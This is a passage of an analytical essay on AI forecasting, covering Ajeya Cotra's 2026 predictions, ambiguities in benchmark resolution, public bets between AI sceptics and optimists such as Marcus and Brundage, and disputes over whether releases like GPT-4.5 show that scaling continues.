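Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Her forecasts were somewhat too optimistic for every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low for revenue. In January 2026 she published new predictions for 31 December on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by then and five that it probably wouldn't. She scored the tasks early, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

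| Prediction for 31 December 2026 | Median or probability | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to about 40) | about a work week |
| Top ECI score | 169 | 166 |
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | close |
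| Make a simple two-hour visual novel | 80% | probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | done |
| Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | not done |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | 20% | not done |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text game or visual novel | 20% | not done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | ambiguous |

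Cotra felt that AI was completing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But if her probabilities were right, about four of the likelier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of the year, and the results as of August were consistent with that. Ten predictions are too few to tell whether her 80% estimates should have been 70% or 90%.

The mathematics prediction is ambiguously worded. By August, AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, and OpenAI's models have since produced the groundbreaking results that accompanied its loss chart. But several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper alone. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considers the prediction beaten in spirit.

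Her ECI forecast looks more accurate than her time horizon forecast. For the ECI, she extrapolated nearly straight from 154 at 15.5 points a year. The 166 belongs to a model from September, and at that rate the last three points would take about ten weeks, so 169 looks like a very good forecast. The time horizon is already around her 80th percentile. Progress in 2026 was therefore roughly on trend by the ECI and well above trend by the time horizon, so a forecaster who had registered only one of them would have drawn a different conclusion about the year.

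By March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra already expected the second miss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. That revision looks too high given METR's November figures. Updating was sensible, but her earlier forecast of 24 hours is the one to score, because otherwise a forecaster could keep whichever guess turned out better.

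She also gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. No company is likely to try this, so even if the prediction were true, it might be hard to confirm.

### Where forecasters expected too little or too much

A benchmark's score at the time of the forecast explains much of the pattern. MATH was at 6.9% and Cybench at 35%, and both rose far more than expected. SWE-bench Verified, at 72%, rose less. This fits the S-shaped curve that many benchmark scores follow, where it is hard to predict when progress will speed up or slow down. For example, the FrontierMath record was about 2% when Cotra registered her 2025 forecasts, and o3 raised it to about 24% roughly a week later.

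Forecast errors have also varied with the type of task. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics in 2021, in 2022 and again in Cotra's list for 2026. But they overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which uses altered images, and Cotra's logistics tasks are roughly on schedule. The underestimates therefore don't justify adding a general allowance for faster progress to every AI forecast, which would have made the SWE-bench forecasts worse.

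### Thresholds near the ceiling

Between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified's questions are probably flawed. The models tested by Epoch AI have, between them, solved 87% of the questions, so the median forecast of 88% was higher than their combined record. If forecasters had been asked whether a model would pass 92%, a No might have meant that progress had stalled or that the remaining questions had no correct answer, and the score alone couldn't distinguish these.

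A yes-or-no threshold can also become too easy to measure progress. Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was a demanding test in 2022, but in July 2026 several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. Another gold in 2027 would therefore be almost useless for measuring how much the models had improved.

Time horizons have no maximum score, but they have the same problem once a model solves most of the long tasks. METR's old set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings. At the current pace, that is over a year of progress, so no one could tell from the measurement whether the model was on trend or many months ahead or behind.

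So few hard tasks are left that the analysis starts to affect how forecasts resolve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. That correction could have decided whether a forecaster won or lost a bet on 13 hours for Opus 4.6.

### Same score, different rules

Steinhardt's MATH questions excluded calculators, because a short program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The highest score under that rule was 69.6% in June 2023. A few weeks later, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when allowed to run code. The restriction was in a clarifying comment and may not have been in the text of the matching Metaculus question. If the GPT-4 result had come before the deadline, two forecasters reading the same question could have disagreed by about 15 points on the correct answer.

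Contamination, in which a model has trained on the test questions or material close to them, is harder to detect. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also reported a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded. Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's training data, so enforcing a rule against contamination depends on what the developer discloses. Cotra tried to avoid this by choosing Slay the Spire 2, which had not yet been released, because a model could have memorised guides to the first game.

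The result can also depend on how much the AI may spend on each task. Cotra sets the limit at roughly what a human would be paid for the same work. She thinks the exact limit seldom matters, because AI usually either fails at any price or succeeds very cheaply. The birthday party may be an exception, because an agent might manage it with more preparation and computing than anyone wants to spend on a child's party. Fable and Sol, two AI models that Cotra used to help with the scoring, reached different conclusions about this task.

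The choice of leaderboard matters because several of these benchmarks have no complete one. The 2025 RE-Bench result was Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and untested models might have scored higher. The Cybench result was Claude Opus 4.5's 32 out of 39, because Anthropic had left out one of the 40 tasks. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. METR doesn't measure every model's time horizon either, and its latest list of missing models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated many models' horizons with a larger set of tasks. Most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, but a question with a sharp threshold could have resolved differently, so forecasters have to specify the version of the benchmark too.

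### Scores without compute

Even a clear benchmark result doesn't establish what caused it. Steinhardt estimated that a larger and better-trained model accounted for about 6 points of the 18-point rise on MATH between 2022 and 2023, and that teaching the model to write out its solutions step by step accounted for about 8 more. On MMLU, by contrast, he thought most of the gain came from scaling up.

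The same uncertainty is much larger in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the assessment as showing that the company's capabilities, measured by AECI, improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The faster pace probably continued mainly because of AI's contribution to research, rather than faster growth in compute. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

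Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so the product grows twelvefold. If compute stopped growing but methods became twelve times as efficient in a year, the product would grow by the same amount, and every benchmark forecast based on the old trend could still come true that year without any scaling.

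## What have critics and proponents of scaling bet on?

Since 2022, optimists and sceptics about AI have bet on university exams, pictures of foxes wearing lipstick, company revenues and whether AI can write a Pulitzer-caliber book. Unlike forecasters, who can miss a benchmark score and publish a new number the next year, bettors have to pay when they lose and must agree on the wording of the bet with someone who disagrees with them. The sceptics have lost, or expect to lose, nearly every bet whose result is already clear. These losses are weak evidence about scaling, because almost all the bets concern what AI can do by a certain date, regardless of the method used.

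### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
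3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious hallucinations (invented facts).
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
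7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Brundage risks ten times what he stands to win, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even.

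Brundage needs AI to complete at least eight of the ten tasks to win. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work in books, screenplays or science, so even if AI completes the other seven, it must also succeed at one of these three.

The terms exclude physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because unpredictable hardware advances could have decided the bet and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also rule out using ten completely separate systems, but allow developers to tailor a system to a task to some degree.

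A panel of judges will decide the bet. The published terms don't name the judges but require both men to agree on them. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, for example $1 million of compute and 10 person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if nobody has tried it, which protects Brundage from losing merely because companies saw no profit in a task such as writing obituaries. But nobody is likely to spend $1 million on compute to settle a bet worth $22,000, so the judges may have to estimate whether a task was feasible without seeing it tested.

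Marcus and Brundage later changed the mathematics task, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. The AI must now convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all 20. Those proofs may quote only theorems and definitions already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or ones that a reader can trace back to such a library within a set number of extra pages. The terms still list that number as "TBA".

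The restriction makes the papers easier, but 20 out of 20 is a strict standard. If a system converts 95% of such papers and its failures are independent, it has a 36% chance of converting all 20. It needs a success rate of nearly 97% for a 50% chance.

### How the ten tasks stand

At the start of 2025, Marcus's *25 AI Predictions for 2025* predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. His *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counted this as correct and said that perhaps no system had solved any. Taylor's outside assessment, *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that AI could not do four, though it could perhaps pass the reading task. The prediction was somewhat safer than the bet, because the bet lets different systems do different tasks. Brundage also stayed confident in 2025. Taylor records Brundage's rough expectation of something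 "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

The biggest change since then has been in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude model. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, verified it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

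AI has now helped produce a computer-checked proof that Marcus puts at 250,000 pages, which improves Brundage's prospects on the tenth task. The proof doesn't complete the task, which involves other people's published proofs and allows no failures.

The proof is also the best candidate so far for the ninth task. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the news amazing but wrote that the proof had taken months of extensive guidance from Alpöge, that current AI could not have found it alone, and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it for doing mathematics. If he is right about the guidance, the proof fails the condition of "little or no human involvement". It may also exceed the allowance of 10 person-weeks, though the terms don't specify whether steering an AI counts as effort. The judges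 would also have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has run into the same difficulty with the $1 million it promised more than 25 years ago for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. It is struggling to decide whether a mathematician who used AI should get the money, according to *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* (וייזברג, 2026). The institute's president told the BBC that the prize rules predate the age of AI.

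For long programs, the best evidence is METR's 50% time horizon of about a work week, but a 50% success rate falls short of the reliable, bug-free code that the bet requires. Ordinary testing can't prove that code has no bugs, so the verdict will depend partly on how thoroughly the judges test it.

AI seems closer to meeting the bet's video game condition, since it had already matched a ten-year-old at games like Pokémon when Planned Obsolescence scored its forecasts in August. The bet requires AI to learn only the basics, but of almost any game and within hours. Planned Obsolescence also found no AI film of festival quality, which is a poor sign for Oscar-caliber screenplays, although a film can fail for reasons other than its script.

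For Brundage to win, AI probably needs to complete all seven ordinary tasks plus one of the three prize-caliber ones, most likely the discovery. With a year to go, that is plausible but looks less likely than not. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That forecast predates every result above, and Marcus's chances have probably fallen since.

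### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

The bet with Brundage grew out of two offers that Musk never accepted. The first was the 2022 challenge to Musk's view that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, in which an AI had to pass three of five tests. Marcus put up $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000 within hours, as Wadhwa and Marcus recount. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website.

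All of the five tests except the kitchen test reappear in the Brundage bet. This list was far easier than Brundage's because none of its tests required prize-caliber work. Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters already thought in June 2022 that Musk's side would probably win. After the progress of 2026, his side would be a clear favorite.

The second offer came after Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him on X, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, contains no list of tasks and names no judge. Taylor later graded Musk's forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Marcus would very likely have won, but with $10 million at stake, Musk might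 have disputed a loss based on a forecast being only "mostly" false.

Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so he had almost nothing to gain from the bet and risked some embarrassment if he lost.

### Barnett and Besiroglu against short timelines

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years at more than 30%. Two researchers who thought this strongly overstated answered with money. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a given date:

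- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, without breaking any
- fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles for Tesla's self-driving software
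- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 to win $500 that at least two milestones would happen by January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 to win $500 that at least two would happen by January 2030.

Google's Minerva result on MATH came within months. Barnett then downloaded the benchmark and found that many of its supposedly competition-level problems needed only routine calculation. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Because both had conceded, nobody had to rule on whether two milestones had strictly been met. In February 2025, traders on a Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, still put their chance of winning at 8%.

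In his retrospective, Barnett concluded that six of the seven milestones had been poor choices, and defended only the dishwashing robot. For instance, a model could score 25% on MMLU by guessing, and programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. The billion-dollar training run would have happened within about three and a half years if compute had kept doubling every six months.

After Barnett conceded, one commenter argued that if slow progress would have refuted short timelines, fast progress should support them, and Barnett should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett changed his forecast by less than that, moving his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had always seen a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so losing on benchmarks could have only a limited effect on his view. That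 seems reasonable, but it also means the bet was never a good test of the question he and his critics cared about most.

### Exams and pictures

Barnett won his next bet, against Bryan Caplan, an economist known for betting on his views. Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his labor economics midterm and thought AI enthusiasm was closer to mass hysteria than to a sensible reaction. He had won 24 public bets in a row at the time, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

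In January 2023, Caplan published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A- on at least five. Otherwise he loses his $500 stake, which he paid in advance. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and substitute an older one. If Tabarrok throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled.

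Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post had got into the training data, so he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the top score.

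Even so, Caplan hasn't conceded. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that base rates had failed him but gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That would be about right for an AI that earned an A on nine exams in ten, but it looks too high now because Barnett can choose any AI available up to 2029. Caplan's grading is also reassuring about the bet's design, since he gave the AI an A even though he had bet against it.

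Scott Alexander had a harder time getting anyone to agree that he had won. In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most such problems, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor thought that the failure reflected something fundamental these systems lack, and that fixing it might require solving AI as a whole.

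They bet $100 each. On 1 June 2025, the best image model would get five prompts, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. They named the writer Gwern to settle any disagreement.

By September 2022 Alexander thought he had already won, and said so in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. In his view, Google's Imagen had correctly drawn the cat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer holding a red basketball. Commenters objected so strongly that Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional labellers look at the pictures.

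| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Chen's labellers |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The labellers thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what followed, including Gwern's ruling. The ball's color was in question again, and Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

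Forecasters misjudged the graders as well as the models. They gave a 90% probability to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which depended on whether Chen was satisfied, but the question resolved No.

Alexander clearly won the bet, but his original forecast of "a few months" did much worse, because under strict grading the problem took nearly three years to solve. GPT-4o still failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key all at once.

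### A bet on an AI market crash

None of these bets concerns whether AI is worth what it costs. The nearest thing to a test of that is a bet from 2025 between Remmelt, who expected an AI crash by 2029, and a trader named Marcus, who is not Gary Marcus. Under the terms in Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt wins $25,000 if the market crashes by the end of 2026 and pays $5,000 if it doesn't. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

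- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

A commenter pointed out that these criteria don't fit Remmelt's own view of how a crash would happen. Remmelt thought the most plausible crash was a collapse in investment, with customers mostly still paying for their subscriptions, but two of the three criteria measure what customers pay. If investors pulled out and data-center construction stopped, Nvidia's revenue might collapse, but Remmelt would still lose the bet unless OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue collapsed too.

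Remmelt agreed that the revenue criteria were an indirect measure and called them a compromise. He had proposed measures of investment, such as a steep fall in venture capital deals or a lower valuation for Anthropic, but the trader didn't want interest rates or tariffs to decide the bet. A company might also avoid a lower valuation by refusing to sell shares at a lower price, and a small top-up round could trigger a threshold based on the amount raised. Remmelt accepted weaker criteria in exchange for the long odds he had asked for. He still expected heavy losses to eventually drive investors away, which would reduce data-center spending.

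In the LessWrong discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a commenter worked out in early 2026 that a crash would now come too late for Remmelt to win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times the threshold, and both companies had probably passed their 2026 thresholds within about two months. The trader had reached the same conclusion and asked for payment.

This result is evidence against a sudden collapse in demand, but poor evidence on whether the gains from scaling repay their cost. The criteria include revenue but not costs, so Remmelt would have lost even if OpenAI had spent ten dollars for each dollar it earned.

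### What odds, donations and reputation reveal

Anyone who risks *S* to win *W* breaks even, on average, when the probability of winning is *S*/(*S* + *W*). A bettor who cares only about money should accept the bet if they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

| Bettor | Backs the claim that | Risks | Could win | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | AI can do 8 of the 10 tasks | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
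| Gary Marcus | AI can do fewer than 8 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Helm-Burger | at least 2 milestones happen by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | at most 1 happens by 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 25% |
| Remmelt | the AI market crashes | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |
| Marcus (the trader) | it doesn't crash | $25,000 | $5,000 | 83% |

These figures are limits on what a bettor believes, and the actual belief may be far from the limit. Someone who gave Brundage an 85% chance of winning would still expect to make $1,300 by taking Gary Marcus's side. The published terms therefore warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Brundage's limit is informative, because few people would risk $20,000 to win $2,000 without great confidence. If his true chance was the 17% that Metaculus gave him, his expected loss was about $16,000.

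Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning. Anyone taking the other side needed to be at least 75% sure. This made the bet a poor reply to the original LessWrong post, whose author had put the chance of dangerous AI at just over 30%. The milestones fell well short of dangerous AI, so they were more likely, but a person could consistently believe the post and decline the bet. The post's author preferred the 2026 version at even odds.

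Remmelt and the trader published their own probabilities next to the odds, which is more useful than the odds alone. Remmelt first put the chance of a crash at about 25%, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average. He later lowered this to 12.5% and expected to lose $1,250, but he kept to the bet. The trader put the chance at 4% and expected to gain $3,800.

A bet is also a poor signal of what someone believes if they expect the world to change before it pays out. Several commenters told Barnett and Besiroglu that a person who believes in imminent, dangerous AI has little use for winnings in 2030. Helm-Burger's possible profit was 33% over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, which he might have beaten with an index fund. A common remedy is for the sceptic to pay at the start and for the believer to repay with a premium if the world is still intact. Caplan has a bet like this with Yudkowsky.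 In the exam bet, Barnett, the optimist about AI, paid first, so the prepayment protected Caplan against non-payment but did not solve this problem.

The signal is also weaker because Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities for the combined $22,000. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as one given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. His break-even chance of winning is still 91%, but he stands to lose or gain only a fifth of the headline amounts.

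A bet can also pay one side in cash and the other in donations. Under the terms of *Growth bet* (2026), Ben Moll takes any winnings in cash. If the philosopher William MacAskill wins, Moll donates $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody holds the money in escrow, and only the bettors' reputations guarantee payment.

For public figures, reputation may well be a larger stake than money. Barnett worried that people would use his loss to say he had been deeply wrong, although he had never been very confident of winning. Years earlier, after losing a bet to Caplan on unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that when a bet ends, it becomes about the bettors' relative status. A reader commenting on Caplan (2016) replied that someone who took long odds and expected to lose nine times in ten would have little reason to protest a loss.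 That is logically right, but audiences tend to remember who won and forget the odds, which gives people a reason to refuse even bets they believe are in their favor. This is another reason not to treat a refusal to bet as an admission of doubt.

### What each bet tests

Either Marcus or Brundage could win their bet without being right about scaling. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with classical, rule-based methods, and wrote at the end of 2025 that such hybrids were starting to rise. If a hybrid did eight of the tasks in 2027, he would owe Brundage $2,000 but could fairly say that scaling alone hadn't been enough. Brundage could lose even if every scaling law held, just because the judges found no AI novel worthy of a Pulitzer.

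| Bet | How the sceptic could lose but be right about scaling | How the optimist could lose but be right about scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus–Brundage | A hybrid system does the tasks | The judges reject the books, films and discoveries |
| Barnett–Besiroglu | Better methods raise scores at the same compute | Scores rise, but a test stays flawed or a company publishes no figures |
| Caplan–Barnett | The AI has seen similar exams in training | Two exams happen to go badly |
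| Alexander–Vitor | A new design, not a larger model, fixes the pictures | The graders are strict about bells and basketballs |
| Market crash | Revenue grows but costs grow faster | Fraud or internal turmoil brings down a company |

The last entry is a risk the trader named himself. Most of his 4% chance of losing came from accidents of this kind.

Alexander's bet came closest to a dispute about scaling, because he and Vitor disagreed about whether better versions of existing systems would be enough. He takes the result as support for his view that understanding is a matter of matching deeper patterns. But the terms covered only the pictures, so he would have won the same $100 with a larger model, a better training method or an entirely new kind of system. Readers can't tell from the images alone which of these led to the improvement.

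Barnett and Besiroglu's milestone of 10³⁰ FLOP or $1 billion of hardware is the only condition in these bets that mentions the size of a training run. Reaching it would have counted against them even if the resulting model had been no better than its predecessor.

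## Why can both sides claim the same result?

Forecasters and bettors can at least argue over written terms. Critics and proponents of scaling had not agreed on any test before the three most disputed model releases of 2025, and after each release both sides claimed to have been right.

### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, proponents of scaling looked at its rank. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* noted that the model led every category of the LMSys arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The post called this a win for the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. xAI was less than two years old, and the post credited the company's success mainly to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

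Marcus looked at Grok 3's mistakes. The model had 15 times the compute of its predecessor, but it described to him an earthquake in Montana that never happened and couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle.

Both observations can be true, since the best model can still make silly mistakes. Neither side had said beforehand how much a 15-fold increase in compute should reduce such errors. Grok 3 was also a poor experiment, because xAI had added reasoning as well as compute. *Grok 3 Scales Up* took the result as an argument for using more compute in both pretraining and answering, and noted that xAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for training.

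GPT-4.5 came out later that month and was a cleaner case because it was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as a step forward in scaling both pretraining and post-training. In *Hot take*, Marcus called it "mostly a nothing burger" that still hallucinated and, on some measures, barely beat the latest Claude.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with the trend in scores across Meta's Llama 3 language models. Meta released eight of these models within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them, and differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. tmychow thinks people were disappointed because they compared it with the many models released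 since GPT-4, which had gained a great deal from better post-training.

This is the proponents' best argument, but tmychow made it after the release and could choose the models and benchmarks. A reader also pointed out that post-training had become more effective between generations, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people watch. That could have put GPT-4.5 on the curve even if its pretraining had fallen short.

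In *GPT 4.5*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw the model as evidence that scaling still brought improvements. He also thought that scaling pretraining alone would no longer bring breakthroughs of the same size.

GPT-5 followed in August. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, found the model barely better than the month-old Grok 4, and worse on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. It also still struggled to follow the rules of chess. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4 and found that its 50% time horizon was 25 times as long. GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, over a slightly longer period, so in both cases the horizon doubled about every six months. GPT-5 therefore looks like a stall compared with the previous month's best model, but like normal progress compared with GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier.

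### The loss figure arrives 21 months late

OpenAI could have settled part of the GPT-4.5 dispute at once by publishing the model's loss, but it didn't do so until 22 November 2026, almost 21 months after the release. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's held-out code is about 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4.

Raschka took the figures as support for his 2025 view that pretraining was not plateauing but had become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. Don't Worry About the Vase used the same chart to credit post-training and reasoning with nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. A critic who had said in 2025 that gains from pretraining were slowing could cite that second conclusion as support.

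We can't even tell from the number whether GPT-4.5 did as well as it should have. Suppose it had ten times GPT-4's compute and the exponent is 0.15, as in the earlier worked example. The reducible part of its loss should then be 29% lower than GPT-4's. OpenAI's later models have reached a loss of 0.76 on this text, so the irreducible loss is no higher than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.15. The loss should therefore have fallen by at least 0.044, but it fell by only 0.034.

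A critic could call that a slowdown. But the chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer between the two models. If the new tokenizer splits the code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's comparable loss is about 0.85 and the fall is 0.06, well above the minimum, which a proponent could call a success. OpenAI could have prevented this argument by publishing, before the run, the loss it expected.

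### Five ways around a criterion

People often switch between the four meanings of "scaling continues" mid-argument. In *Hot take*, Marcus moves from hallucinations to an 8.48% fall in Nvidia's share price that day, and then to the lack of a viable business model. The hallucinations concern capabilities, while the share price and the business model concern whether the gains are worth their cost. A proponent could prove that GPT-4.5's loss was exactly on its curve without answering any of these points. OpenAI also switched criteria by emphasising that conversations with GPT-4.5 felt more natural, which is hard to measure and which no scaling law predicts.

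When a gain comes from a new method, the two sides can also disagree about whether that method counts as scaling. This happened with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI scores sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. The Algorithmic Bridge counts this as scaling, arguing that if you find a wall, "you just change the thing you scale". Marcus agrees that test-time compute is a new thing to scale, but says companies turned to it because adding data and training compute no longer brought the massive returns it once had. They agree on most of the facts. Supporters can claim almost any success if "scaling" covers every method that uses more compute, while critics can discount almost any success if "pure scaling" excludes every model with a new technique, because developers always add new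 techniques.

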